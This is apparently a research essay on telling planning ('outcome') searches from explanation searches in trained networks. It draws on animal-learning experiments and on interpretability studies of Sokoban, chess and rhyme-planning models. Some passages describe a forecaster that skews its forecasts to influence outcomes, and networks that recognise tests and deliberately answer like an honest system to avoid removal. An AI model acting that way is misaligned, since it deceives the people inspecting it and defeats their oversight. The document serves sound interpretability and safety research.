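Suppose a press produces a pellet half the time and nothing arrives without a press, so ΔP is 0.5. If the experimenter starts delivering free pellets, so that one is also 50% likely when the rat does nothing, ΔP falls to zero. Food follows pressing as often as before, but pressing no longer makes food more likely, so a goal-directed rat should stop.

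Free food might also make an animal respond less by filling it up or distracting it. *Controlling one's world* accounts for this in an experiment with marmosets that had learned to earn two juices with two different actions. The experimenters gave them free juice that was either the same kind as the earned juice or the other kind. Both are equally filling, but only the same kind makes the action pointless. The marmosets counted as goal-directed if they responded less when the free juice matched the earned juice than when it didn't.

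The two criteria need separate tests. *Thalamocortical and corticothalamic pathways differentially contribute to goal-directed behaviors in the rat* reports running both tests on the same rats while inhibiting one of two brain pathways, and finds that the pathways contribute differently to goal-directed behavior.

### The chicks that chased their food away

Both of these tests weaken an animal's reason to act. A harsher test reverses the effect of the action. Hershberger (1986), in *An approach through the looking-glass*, put 40 hungry young chicks, one at a time, into a narrow runway with a food cup that moved whenever they did. For 20 of them, the cup moved in the same direction as the chick and twice as far. A chick that walked 5 cm towards the cup ended up 5 cm further from it, and could reach it only by walking away and letting it catch up. For the other 20, the cup moved half as far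 as the chick, so they could reach it by walking towards it as usual, but had to walk further.

Each chick had ten trials a day for ten days, and one minute per trial to reach the cup. For half of each group, the walls moved with the cup.

| What moved | Cup moved half as far as the chick | Cup moved twice as far as the chick |
|---|---|---|
| The cup alone | 99% of trials successful | 35% |
| The cup and the walls | 94% | 22% |

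Half of the chicks in the hardest condition never mastered reaching the cup, even from the nearest starting point, 7.6 cm away. When Hershberger switched the apparatus off at the end, every group reached the cup in at least 96% of trials, so the chicks hadn't lost their appetite or their ability to walk to food.

One chick in the hardest condition did well, failing only 6 of its last 60 trials. It stood sideways with its head up and sidestepped until a piece of glitter tape on the wall above the cup was in front of it. Then it lowered its head and ate. If it lowered its head too early, it chased the cup away, as the other chicks did. It had apparently learned a routine that worked as long as it didn't look at the food.

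Hershberger concluded that approaching is automatic feedback control. The chick selects what it wants to see up close, and a fixed mechanism turns the difference between that and what it sees into steps. When the experimenter reverses the effect of the steps, the same mechanism increases the difference, and the thermostat with the rewired heater fails in the same way.

Heyes and Dickinson cited this kind of persistence as evidence that the chicks did not believe approaching gave them access to food. The philosopher Colin Allen and the biologist Marc Bekoff objected that the chicks still got food on about 30% of trials, which might be enough to sustain the belief. In reply, Heyes and Dickinson described a pigeon that had learned that a small visual signal meant food. The experimenters then withheld the food whenever the pigeon pecked the signal. The pecking died away, so food followed the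 signal again, and the pecking resumed. The pigeon went through two full cycles in 40 trials. This is hard to explain if the bird was choosing what to do by its results, because it resumed pecking after *not* pecking had brought food.

Hershberger's reading is compatible with Heyes and Dickinson's, because a chick can have a target without working out which movements would reach it. So if a network fails to adapt when the effects of its outputs change, that counts against a search that compares outputs by their effects. A fixed mechanism could still be pushing towards a result.

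Heyes and Dickinson also explain why the test needs unusual links between actions and outcomes to distinguish rational actions from blind reactions. Evolution has fitted animals to their usual surroundings, so even blind reactions look rational there. Training likewise fits a network to its training data, where the fault-finder's accurate diagnoses are also the ones that get the water running.

### Four interventions on a network

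Suppose an inspector finds what looks like a search inside a trained network and doesn't know whether it works like the fault-finder or the valve-chooser. The network's parameters stay fixed throughout, so any change in the output must come from recalculation, not new learning. Withholding food served the same purpose in the rats' final test.

The inspector could begin by **changing the evidence**. Suppose the log, which originally showed a sudden loss of pressure, now shows a slow decline. A blocked filter produces a slow decline 80% of the time, a seized bearing 10% and a broken gauge 5%. The fault-finder's probability for a blocked filter should then rise from 20% to 93%. A valve-chooser should also respond to evidence, for example by avoiding a valve that a new reading shows is jammed. But if the evidence shows that the pipe is dry, the valve-chooser should change its plan and keep its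 target rather than accept a dry pipe.

An inspector can **change what the network represents its output as causing**, either by telling it that someone has rewired the valves or by finding and editing its internal representation of the wiring. The valve-chooser should then switch commands, while the fault-finder should keep the same diagnosis even if told that the repair crew has mixed up its labels. This intervention is the equivalent of Hershberger's moving cup, and it applies the adaptation test of Kenton and colleagues to a part of a network.

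**Replacing the suspected target** resembles devaluation, but the inspector can also write in a new goal instead of only spoiling the old one. The AI safety researcher John Wentworth proposed such an edit as a way of making a system safe in a 2022 post, *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment*. He suggested that if training produces a general-purpose search that takes its goal as an input, developers could find where the network stores the goal and insert one they prefer. This would work only if such a search exists and the network has internal concepts that can express the new goal. A test needs only a simple replacement, such as changing "normal flow" to "no flow".

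Changing the fixed outcome can affect an explanation search and an outcome search in exactly the same way. The waterworks' program for inferring which valve the operator had opened and its program for choosing a valve both fixed the outcome at "normal flow", which had probabilities of 1, 0.37 and 0.14 for the three valves. If the inspector changes the fixed outcome to "no flow", the probabilities become 0, 0.63 and 0.86. The first program then infers the cause of a dry pipe and the second chooses a valve to produce one, but both give the second valve 42% and the third 58%.

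When the next sensor reading shows normal flow, the program should replace the edited value with that reading if the value was evidence, but keep it and look for a way to stop the flow if it was a target.

Finally, the inspector could **cut the link between output and effect**, as in contingency degradation, by telling the network that nobody has connected its commands to the valves. Every choice of valve would then lead to the same flow, so the chooser that had picked the first valve 67% of the time should pick each valve a third of the time, unless some other preference, such as saving electricity, breaks the tie. A fault-finder should print the same diagnoses as before, even if its printouts go straight into a shredder.

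| Intervention | Explanation search | Outcome search |
|---|---|---|
| Change the evidence | The answer follows the evidence | The plan may change, but the target stays |
| Change what each output causes | No change | Switches to the output that now reaches the target |
| Replace the suspected target | Explains the new value until fresh evidence replaces it | Plans for the new value and keeps it despite contrary readings |
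| Cut the link to any effect | No change | The target no longer favours any output |

The interventions on effects separate the two searches most clearly, because one column shows no change. The other two interventions help show which internal value is evidence and which is a target.

A response to a new target doesn't prove that the network is searching, either. In *Associative theories of goal-directed behaviour*, de Wit and Dickinson (2009) distinguish two accounts of how goals lead to actions. In the first, thinking of a goal brings to mind an action that has achieved it before. In the second, the agent starts with the possible actions and then considers their outcomes. A network that worked the first way would have a table linking "normal flow" to one command and "no flow" to another, and would pass the retargeting test without comparing any candidates.

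Combining two targets could reveal whether a network relies on a table. In *The syntax and semantics of goals*, Abel and Ho (2026) distinguish combining goals from combining the behaviours that suit each goal separately. In their example, a rat knows two routes to a big cheese, one past a small blue cheese and the other past a small pink one. Averaging the routes might take it straight to the big cheese, missing both small ones, while a rat that wanted all three would plan a new route. For the waterworks, suppose the first valve fills only the north tank, the second half-fills both tanks, and the third fills only the south tank. Given the target "some water in each tank", a network with a table might alternate between the first and third valves, whereas a search would find the second.

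### When an honest forecaster changes its answer

The most serious confound is that an honest forecaster that has to predict the effects of its own output also changes its answer when those effects change.

When the newspaper published a forecast q, the first bank's true chance of failure was 0.2 + 0.5q. The honest forecast was therefore 0.4, and the forecast with the lowest expected Brier penalty was 0. Suppose a limit on withdrawals halves the effect of the forecast, so that the true chance becomes 0.2 + 0.25q. The honest forecast falls to about 0.27. The expected penalty becomes 0.2 − 0.15q + 0.5q², which is lowest at 0.15, so a forecaster that minimizes its expected penalty raises its forecast from 0 to 0.15. Because both forecasters adapt to the change, an inspector who treated any adaptation as a sign of an outcome search would misclassify the honest one.

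The remedy is to change the effects while keeping the correct answer the same. For the bank, the inspector can vary how strongly depositors react and adjust the underlying risk so that 0.4 always remains correct:

| True chance of failure | Honest forecast | Forecast with the lowest expected penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 + 0.5q | 0.4 | 0 |
| 0.3 + 0.25q | 0.4 | 0.35 |
| 0.4, whatever the forecast | 0.4 | 0.4 |

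The honest forecaster should now give the same answer every time, and the steering forecaster should not.

It is easier to alter a consequence that has nothing to do with whether the answer is true. The inspector might tell the fault-finder that a diagnosis of "seized bearing" would shut the waterworks for a week. The closure would come after the fault, so the probability of a seized bearing should stay at 50%. If it drops to 30%, something in the network is lowering it because of the closure.

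But the inspector has to make sure that the news about closures isn't evidence about the fault. A waterworks might plan a long closure for bearing failures because they are rare, and a program that seeks only the correct diagnosis could reasonably infer their rarity from the plan. The inspector can avoid this by tossing a coin to decide which diagnosis leads to a closure, and telling the network that the choice was made this way.

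A similar test swaps what is at stake in two equally likely outcomes. Suppose a power surge will burn out one of the two identical pumps, and pump A supplies a hospital while pump B supplies a fountain. The crew will protect whichever pump the network rates as more likely to burn out. Since the outcomes are equally likely, the network should give each pump 50%. If it gives pump A 60%, the cause could be an unrelated bias, such as favouring whichever pump the description mentions first. The inspector therefore switches the pipes so that B supplies the hospital. If the extra ten points stay with A, the hospital isn't the cause. If they move to B, the estimate depends on what the crew's protection would achieve.

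This control uses the same idea as consequence invariance, and it also depends on the prior. If hospital pumps usually get better maintenance, an honest network might give them a lower chance of burning out. The inspector would need to supply the maintenance records, or check that the network gives equal estimates when nobody will act on the estimates.

Friedman and Duede describe a precedent in how philosophers distinguish belief from acceptance. Acceptance varies with the practical stakes, while belief responds to evidence and should remain the same across contexts. To tell whether someone believes a claim or only accepts it, one can vary the practical stakes or the evidence and see whether the person still treats the claim as true.

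A forecaster that simulates a planner causes a different kind of false alarm. Doering, Malladi and colleagues (2026), in *Structured Machine Theory of Mind from Agent Trajectories*, built a network that predicts which of 24 destinations, in six categories, a simulated pedestrian is heading for. The network estimates what the pedestrian prefers and which places he believes are open, then combines these estimates with his route so far to make its prediction. When the researchers changed the estimated preference to a different activity, the predicted destinations shifted to places suited to it. Marking a place as closed in the estimated beliefs made the network less likely to predict that place, though "in a complex way".

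The network's output is a forecast, and the preferences represented inside it are the pedestrian's. An inspector who edited those preferences without knowing what they represented would see the result that the table of interventions predicts for an outcome search, and could mistake the network's search for one. To avoid this mistake, the inspector could change the consequences of releasing the forecast, for example by telling the network that a café will pay its owners if the forecast names it. An honest forecast shouldn't change if the pedestrian never learns of the arrangement.

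These controls can show that a particular consequence affects the answer, but they can't rule out every consequence. If a network selected answers only for their effect on the fountain, closing the waterworks would not change its answer unless the closure stopped the fountain. Inspectors will have to choose consequences that a network could plausibly have learned to pursue, and a network with an unusual goal could pass every test they think of.

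### Searches that don't respond

A search may still be an outcome search even if an intervention has no effect. Heyes and Dickinson give an example in which rats learn to work for a sugar solution while hungry, and an experimenter then makes them thirsty, expecting their desire for the solution to change. Dickinson and Dawson found that the rats' behaviour changes only if they have previously consumed the solution and food pellets while thirsty. An experimenter who didn't know this might conclude that the rats had no goal, when making them thirsty had failed to change what they wanted.

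The same thing can happen if a network is told that valves have been rewired but doesn't understand. The inspector should therefore first check that the network can identify which valve each command now opens. Rajcic and Søgaard describe a related method, from Everitt and colleagues, that estimates a system's capabilities before judging how willing it is to use them for a task. But a network that answers correctly may still not use the information when it chooses a command. According to the title of the study that defines ΔP, people with obsessive-compulsive disorder can know what their actions cause without acting on that knowledge.

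Training can also replace a search with a habit. *Investigating habits* describes how rats press a lever less once its food reward is devalued, if their training stopped soon after they learned the task. After much longer training, rats often keep pressing for food they no longer want. A network that has produced the same command millions of times in training may likewise have memorized that command, even if it compared alternatives earlier on. Such a habit isn't an outcome search, although training reinforced it because of its outcome, and the network would need retraining to adapt to new wiring.

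Many systems probably contain a mixture of habit and goal-directed control. Dickinson recalled that devaluation left "some residual responding", which he and his colleagues suspected was habitual (quoted in the lecture slides *minor action puzzle*). According to *Actions and Habits*, the two systems add together to control behaviour. Suppose a network sends the first valve's command 90% of the time, and still sends it 30% of the time after the inspector has rewired the valves. The remaining 30% might come from a habit or from an edit that didn't fully work, and the percentage alone doesn't show which.

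Edits to a network's internal activity can also cause uninformative changes in its output. If a value normally lies between −2 and 2 and the inspector sets it to 20, later parts of the network receive inputs unlike any in training, and the output may change because the network has broken down. The inspector can keep each value in its normal range by copying values from a real run with a different target, although the combination may still be unfamiliar. The inspector can also make random edits of the same size. If those change the valve as often as the edit to the target does, the result is weak evidence about the target's role.

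A network may also use one internal value, such as "water is flowing", for both the present flow and the target flow. Replacing that value changes a belief and a desire together. If both are now set to "flowing", the network has no reason to open a valve, and the inspector could easily mistake this for the absence of a goal. A better edit would change the value only where it feeds into the score, not where it feeds into the forecast, but this requires a detailed map of the network. Doering and colleagues avoid the problem by giving beliefs and preferences separate channels and training each on labels from the simulator, but an ordinary trained network has no such labels.

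Some networks may recognise that they are being tested. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Needham and colleagues asked language models to judge whether transcripts came from tests or real use. The best model scored 0.83 and people scored 0.92, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* noted that it had become more common for models to distinguish tests from real use.

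If the network recognises the news about rewired valves as fiction, it will expect its commands to do what they always did, or nothing at all, so it has no reason to change them. This could hide an outcome search even if the network isn't trying to deceive anyone. A network that expects its developers to remove outcome searches might also deliberately answer as the fault-finder would. Realistic situations would help, as would editing the network's representation of the wiring instead of describing new wiring in the input.

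### Planting searches of both kinds

The test can go wrong in many ways, so an inspector needs to know how often it gives the wrong answer. Engineers can measure this by building networks with known searches and giving them to inspectors who don't know which is which. Animal researchers can't do the same, because they can't build a rat with a known mind.

The false-positive rate is the share of planted explanation searches that the test flags as outcome searches. The false-negative rate is the share of planted outcome searches that it misses. If the test flags 4 of 40 explanation searches and 32 of 40 outcome searches, the false-positive rate is 10% and the false-negative rate is 20%.

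Those error rates could make the test almost useless if outcome searches are rare. Suppose a large network contains 1,000 internal searches, of which 10 are outcome searches. The test would flag 8 of those 10, along with 99 of the 990 explanation searches, so only 8 of its 107 alarms, or about 7%, would be correct. With a false-positive rate of 0.1%, about 8 in 9 alarms would be correct. But to be 95% confident that the rate is below 0.1%, engineers would have to test around 3,000 planted explanation searches without a false alarm.

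The choice of planted searches matters as much as their number. If every planted planner controls valves and every planted explainer reads logs, a test could score perfectly just by detecting valves. The programs that infer and choose valves are a better pair because they share an algorithm and a subject. The collection should also include the cases most likely to cause mistakes, such as an honest forecaster whose answer affects the outcome, a network that simulates a planner, and a memorized habit that involves no search.

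Engineers must also check that they planted what they intended to. A network trained to choose valves may learn a lookup table instead of a search, and counting it as an outcome search would make the error rates wrong. For small programs, engineers can set the parameters directly so that the network carries out known steps. Doering and colleagues similarly argue for starting with simulated pedestrians, because without known beliefs and preferences to compare with, nobody can tell whether a model has inferred mental states or learned something that is only correlated with them.

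A detector can also go wrong because of how engineers create the examples. Rajcic and Søgaard describe work by Xu and Rivera, who trained classifiers to distinguish the internal activity of networks trained with sparse feedback from that of networks trained with dense feedback, and took sparse feedback to correspond to goal-directedness. Such a classifier could succeed by detecting the type of training, whether or not the networks had goals. To guard against this, engineers could produce both kinds of search by several methods and test the detector only on networks made by a method that wasn't used in its training. A planted search may still be tidier than one that arises by itself in a large network, where the candidates, score and target might be spread over many parts. Error rates measured on planted searches are therefore more likely to be too low than too high.

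## What interventions on trained networks have shown

Researchers have read and edited the internal states of several networks that seem to search. The clearest results come from networks that play games, where success is clearly defined. Results for language models are harder to interpret, because an apparent plan for a text may instead be a prediction of it.

### Rewriting a plan in a box-pushing game

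In the puzzle game Sokoban, the player pushes boxes around a walled grid until each one is on a target square. The player can't pull boxes, so a careless push can make the puzzle unsolvable. Networks can learn to play Sokoban well from rewards alone, without anyone giving them a model of the game or a planning procedure.

Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, studied such a network on boards with four boxes. They trained probes to predict, from the network's activity at each square, whether the agent would later step onto the square, and from which side, and whether it would later push a box off the square, and in which direction. These probes did far better than probes given only the board. Their predictions usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets, and became more accurate when the researchers made the agent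 stand still for five steps before its first move.

The researchers then edited the routes. They built levels with a short route and a long one, either for the agent or for a box. The agent normally takes the short route. The edit marked the squares of the short route as ones the agent would never use, and added the direction that begins the long route. They counted the edit as a success only if the agent then solved the level by the long route. As a control, they made edits of similar size in random directions.

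| Edit | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's route | 94.6% | 90.1% | 98.8% |
| Random control | 33.7% | 29.8% | 27.8% |
| Box's route | 56.2% | 72.7% | 80.6% |
| Random control | 31.5% | 30.9% | 4.1% |

The random edits succeeded surprisingly often, and for the agent's route their success rates had standard deviations of more than 30 percentage points. This may be because each level had only two routes, so an edit that happened to disrupt the short one left only the long one. The 200 levels of each kind were also rotated and reflected versions of 25 designs. The gap in success rates between real and random edits is still large, especially for boxes in the third layer.

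When researchers edited a state meaning "the box will leave this square to the right", the agent's behaviour changed to match the edit, so the state works as an instruction. If it were only a forecast, the edit would have made it wrong without changing the behaviour. But the researchers repeated part of the edit at every step, so the experiment doesn't show whether the network would have restored its original plan once the editing stopped. It also doesn't show why the network preferred the short route. Similarly, someone who overwrote the valve-chooser's command would change which valve opened without learning how the program had ranked the valves.

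### How the network builds its routes

Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, came closer to finding the score. They studied another network with the same architecture and didn't need probes, because individual channels in its hidden state already represented the routes. A channel is a grid of numbers, one for each square of the board. High activity at a square in a "right" channel means a box there will go right.

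Of the network's 96 channels, 59 held parts of routes. Erasing what these channels had stored from the previous step reduced the share of levels solved by 57.6%, while doing the same to the other 37 channels reduced it by 10.5%. Erasing a random 37 of the 59 route channels still caused a drop of 41.3%, so the number of channels explains only part of the difference. Editing the channels for box and agent movement changed the action the agent was about to take in 88.1% of cases.

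They also worked out how the network builds the routes:

1. It marks a few squares next to each box and each target.
2. Fixed patterns of weights extend these marks square by square, forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. The patterns encode where each push would move a box.
3. Walls and other obstacles produce negative activity, which spreads back along a route and erases it.
4. If two routes start from the same square in different directions, the stronger one suppresses the weaker.

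When the researchers cut the connections behind the last step, both routes stayed active. When they made the weights that extend routes 1.4 times as strong, the network solved a 40×40 level, though it had trained on 10×10 boards.

This looks like an outcome search. The candidates are routes, and the activity that determines which one is chosen depends on where the pushes would take a box, so the network scores each route by where it leads in its model of the world. Taufeeque and colleagues conclude that the network is an agentic mesa-optimizer and compare the activity in its route channels to a value function, which estimates how good an action is.

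That value function differs from the training reward. In training, every step reduced the agent's reward by 0.1, but activity in the route channels doesn't fall as routes get longer. The network usually takes the shorter route because its search connects a box to its target sooner along that route, and Taufeeque and colleagues used this timing to make the agent take the longer of two paths. The preference for short routes comes from the timing of the search, so an inspector who read only the activity levels would miss it.

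Neither set of edits establishes direction of fit by itself. A network that reconstructed how a box had got from one square to another in a finished game might also search from both ends and erase routes that run into walls. The Sokoban network is a planner because the box hasn't reached the target yet and because the network's output moves the agent. We know both facts from how the researchers set up the game, but an inspector would have to discover the equivalent facts about a large language model.

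Changing the effects of the agent's moves would give better evidence. Bush and colleagues give examples in which walls appear or disappear during a level and the agent changes its plan. A new wall changes what a push would achieve, so an outcome search should respond this way, but they show this only in selected examples. If someone swapped the left and right controls, the network would probably fail as Hershberger's chicks did, because the effect of each push is built into its weights. That failure wouldn't show that the network lacks an outcome search.

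### Looking ahead in chess

Leela Chess Zero is a chess engine that combines a neural network with an external search through possible moves. The network reads a position once and gives a probability to every legal move. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (2024), Jenner, Kapur and colleagues removed the external search and asked whether the network looks ahead by itself.

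In one puzzle, White wins by moving a knight to g6, where a pawn has to take it, and then giving checkmate with a rook on h4. If the network looks ahead, information about h4 should affect its decision to move the knight, even though the rook moves two turns later.

They tested this by activation patching, which replaces part of a network's activity with activity from another input. For each puzzle, they made a small change to the board that altered Leela's choice but hardly affected a weaker network. They then copied the activity at one square from the altered board into Leela's processing of the original. In the tenth layer, patching the destination of the third move lowered the log odds of the correct first move by 1.88 on average, enough to reduce a probability of 50% to 13%. Patching the most important other square in each puzzle, excluding the changed square and the destination of the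 first move, lowered them by only 0.55 on average, enough to reduce 50% to 37%.

They also found a single connection that carries information from the third move's destination back to the first's. Setting it to zero lowered the log odds by more than 1.5 in over 10% of puzzles, and had a far larger effect than setting the other 4,095 connections in the same part of the network to zero together.

These results apply to a selected set of positions. Jenner and colleagues started with 900,000 puzzles and kept the 22,500 that Leela solved and the weaker network didn't, and they don't claim that Leela looks ahead in every position. A network could also use information about one future move without comparing several. Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, adds evidence that the network considers more than one sequence of moves and can process positions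 up to seven moves ahead, though this depends heavily on the position. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) repeats the patching analyses on "forgotten" puzzles to test whether look-ahead had failed there or something else had overridden it. According to its subtitle, learned priors override look-ahead, which means a search can be present without determining the output.

Leela's direction of fit is less obvious than the Sokoban network's. Its probabilities could forecast a strong player's move or be used to choose one, and looking ahead would help with both. The patching experiments show that the network uses information about future moves, but not whether it does so to win or to predict.

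### Choosing the rhyme before writing the line

The same ambiguity is more serious in a language model. In 2025, Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic studied how the company's model Claude 3.5 Haiku completes a rhyming couplet. Given the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it," the model wrote a second line ending in "rabbit". Using a tool that breaks a network's activity into recognisable features, they found that features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line.

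In *Planning or Improvisation?*, Jacopin (2026) argues that the sharpest evidence for planning is an experiment in which Lindsey and colleagues suppressed those two features and added one for "green". The change affected the ending only when they made it at the line break. In a separate test on 25 poems, adding a feature for a chosen word made the line end with that word 70% of the time. Lindsey and colleagues found features for a planned word in only about half of the poems they examined, so either their tool missed some features or the model doesn't always plan.

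A word can be decodable from a network's activity without influencing what the network writes. *Where's the Plan?* (2026) therefore distinguishes places in the network where the coming rhyme can be decoded from places where replacing the activity changes the rhyme. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) also requires causal evidence and divides planning into two parts. In forward planning, a representation of a word causes the model to produce that word later. In backward planning, the representation also shapes the words that lead up to that word. For example, a model reading "The capital of Texas" may already represent "Austin", and this representation may cause it to write "Austin" after "is". This would be forward planning but not backward planning, because the model would have written "is" anyway.

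The experiments used Qwen-3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. One task was to continue "Someone who handles financial records is". The answer, "accountant", requires "an" before it. Only the 14-billion-parameter model reliably chose "an" when needed, while the smallest models always chose "a". Turning off the features for the coming noun worsened the performance of models that had correctly chosen "an". Multiplying those features by five corrected many of the failures, but multiplying random features didn't help.

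The results for couplets were weaker. When Hanna and Ameisen replaced the rhyme features at the end of the first line, the larger models switched to the new rhyme about 40% of the time. Without any edit, the best model rhymed correctly about 60% of the time. But the words leading up to the ending suited the new rhyme no better than the original words did. The larger models therefore planned forwards, but showed little sign of planning backwards from the rhyme to the words before it.

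Jacopin tried to reproduce the line-break result in four open models with up to 2.6 billion parameters. In all 247 combinations of prompt and added feature that had a detectable effect, the edit worked best on the last token before the rhyme, not at the line break. Random features also had their largest effect there, but it was much smaller. In the most thorough test, he replaced all of the model's activity at the line break with activity from a nearly identical poem with a different rhyme. This moved the rhyme in 11 of 1,260 lines, compared with 4 without the replacement. He describes this as a boundary condition on the original finding, not a refutation. His models were far smaller than Claude, and because he had to find features by a different method, he may have missed some plans.

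Size probably isn't the only reason for the difference. In *What's the plan?* (2026), steering the rhyme at the line break worked in Gemma2 9B but not in Llama 3.1 8B, a model of similar size.

### A forecast of the line or a plan for it

Even if the "rabbit" feature in Claude does what Lindsey and colleagues think, it could still be part of a forecast. Someone who saw the first line of a couplet and had to guess the second, word by word, should guess the rhyme first, because the poet probably had one in mind. If something changed her guess from "rabbit" to "green", she would also expect different words before it. Guessing the ending early would help a language model trained to predict text for the same reason. On this reading, "rabbit" is a hypothesis about how the line will end, and editing it has the effects that the experiments found. Backward planning also fits, since a forecaster who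 expects "accountant" should predict "an" before it.

The "rabbit" feature can be read as a plan because Claude was writing the line itself, so there was no finished line for the feature to match. The feature helped make the line end in "rabbit", and the model chose the words before it to fit. This resembles Velleman's account of intention as a self-fulfilling belief. Whether a model plans may also depend on its training. Hanna and Ameisen suggest that ordinary pretraining puts little pressure on a model to plan, because it always supplies the correct next word, even after a mistake. They expect more pressure in reinforcement learning on a model's own output, where a badly planned line leads to a bad ending.

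The edits so far don't favour either reading, because changing the feature should change the line under both. The model selected "rabbit" because such lines tend to end that way if the feature is a forecast, or because of what writing the word would bring about if the feature is a plan chosen by an outcome search.

To test whether the model is forecasting an ending or selecting one for its effects, an inspector could choose couplets for which it expects "rabbit" and "habit" equally often. She tells the model that a poet finished the couplet years ago and asks it to guess the missing line. She also tells it which of the two endings, chosen by coin toss, will get the couplet into an anthology if the model gives it. The toss can't affect what the poet wrote, so a forecaster should ignore it. If the features at the line break match the ending chosen by the toss, the model is selecting an ending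 for its effects.

If they don't, she can ask the model to write its own line under the same arrangement. A change here would be harder to interpret, because a model predicting an ambitious poet would also favour the ending that got into the anthology. So she could ask for one line by a poet who wants to be published and another by a poet who hates anthologies. If the preference reverses with the poet, it probably belongs to the character the model is simulating. If it stays the same, it is more likely to be the model's own.

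### Networks that fit the past

There is less evidence about explanation searches. In 2023, Johannes von Oswald and colleagues argued that transformers, the type of network behind most language models, can fit a linear regression to the examples in their prompt. They called this mesa-optimization because the network appears to minimize a regression error of its own. Jenner and colleagues note that work of this kind used models trained on simple tasks specifically for research.

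Suppose the prompt pairs 1 with 2.1 and 2 with 3.9, and asks what goes with 3. The best-fitting line through zero has a slope of 1.98, so the answer is 5.94. If an inspector changes 3.9 to 5.9, the slope becomes 2.78 and the answer 8.34. A line's score is its error on the pairs already in the prompt, and the network's output can't change those pairs, so this optimization has the direction of fit of a belief. Taufeeque and colleagues similarly say that it doesn't amount to agentic behaviour.

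However, the network may have learned a formula that gives the slope directly, without a search. It would then respond to every changed pair just as a network that compared many slopes would. To show that it searches, an inspector would have to find slopes that it considered and rejected.

Doering and colleagues' network predicts the behavior of simulated pedestrians, and also explains their earlier walks by inferring preferences and beliefs from them. Replacing the preferences with those for another activity raised the probability of destinations suited to that activity by an average of 0.14 to 0.34. Marking a pedestrian's actual destination as closed in the belief channel lowered its probability by only 0.015 for familiar pedestrians and 0.024 for new ones. When the researchers averaged the results for each pedestrian to account for repeated walks, this effect was no longer clearly distinguishable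 from chance for familiar pedestrians.

These attitudes belong to the simulated pedestrians, not the network. Still, editing the beliefs had little effect, even though the pedestrians avoid places they believe are closed and the researchers trained the belief channel on the correct answers. A weak response to an edit in an ordinary network would therefore be poor evidence that the network has no such representation.

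Doering and colleagues also compared the edited predictions with what the simulated pedestrians would do if their beliefs or preferences really changed in the same way. The network's top choice matched the pedestrian's new destination in only 6% to 22% of cases, although the right destination was among its top five much more often than chance. An edit can therefore move a prediction in the right direction without accurately predicting what a pedestrian with a different belief or desire would do.

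### The missing comparison

None of these experiments gives the same test to a planner and to a search for explanations, so they can't show how often the test would mistake one for the other. The Sokoban network suggests a way to make the comparison. Researchers could train three kinds of network with the same architecture on the same boards:

- A **player** sees a board and chooses the next button to press.
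- A **historian** sees the first and last boards of someone else's finished game and works out which button that person pressed first.
- A **forecaster** sees a board and some of another player's earlier games, and predicts which button that player will press next.

All three would probably represent routes from boxes to targets and output a button. If the historian searches at all, it searches for explanations. The forecaster is the hardest case because it may simulate the other player's search.

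Each network would also receive two labels, one for what the buttons did in the other person's game and one for what they do when the network itself outputs them. Each label would indicate whether the left and right buttons were swapped, and the networks would see both settings of each label in training.

| Network | Buttons swapped in the other person's game | Effects of the network's own output swapped |
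|---|---|---|
| Player | No change | Swaps left and right |
| Historian | Swaps left and right | No change |
| Forecaster | Swaps left and right | No change |

Two labels let an inspector check that a network can account for swapped buttons and then see which swap affects its answer. With only one, she might mistake the historian's response to evidence about a past game for concern about the effects of its own answer. She could also edit the networks' internal representations of the labels.

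Editing the target square would be less informative, because the player and the historian should both redraw their routes, and both could restore the original square the next time they looked at the board. In Sokoban, the network sees the target on the board, so correcting it from the board doesn't show that it is a belief.

With many separately trained networks of each kind, the researchers could measure the test's error rates. They should also repeat Bush and colleagues' route edits on the historians. If those edits changed the historians' reports as easily as they changed the player's moves, a high success rate would show only that a network uses its stored route.

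Researchers could run the couplet test on the same language model before and after reinforcement learning on its own writing. If Hanna and Ameisen are right about the pressure to plan, the model should plan backward more after the training. The coin toss would show whether it had also begun to choose endings for their effects.
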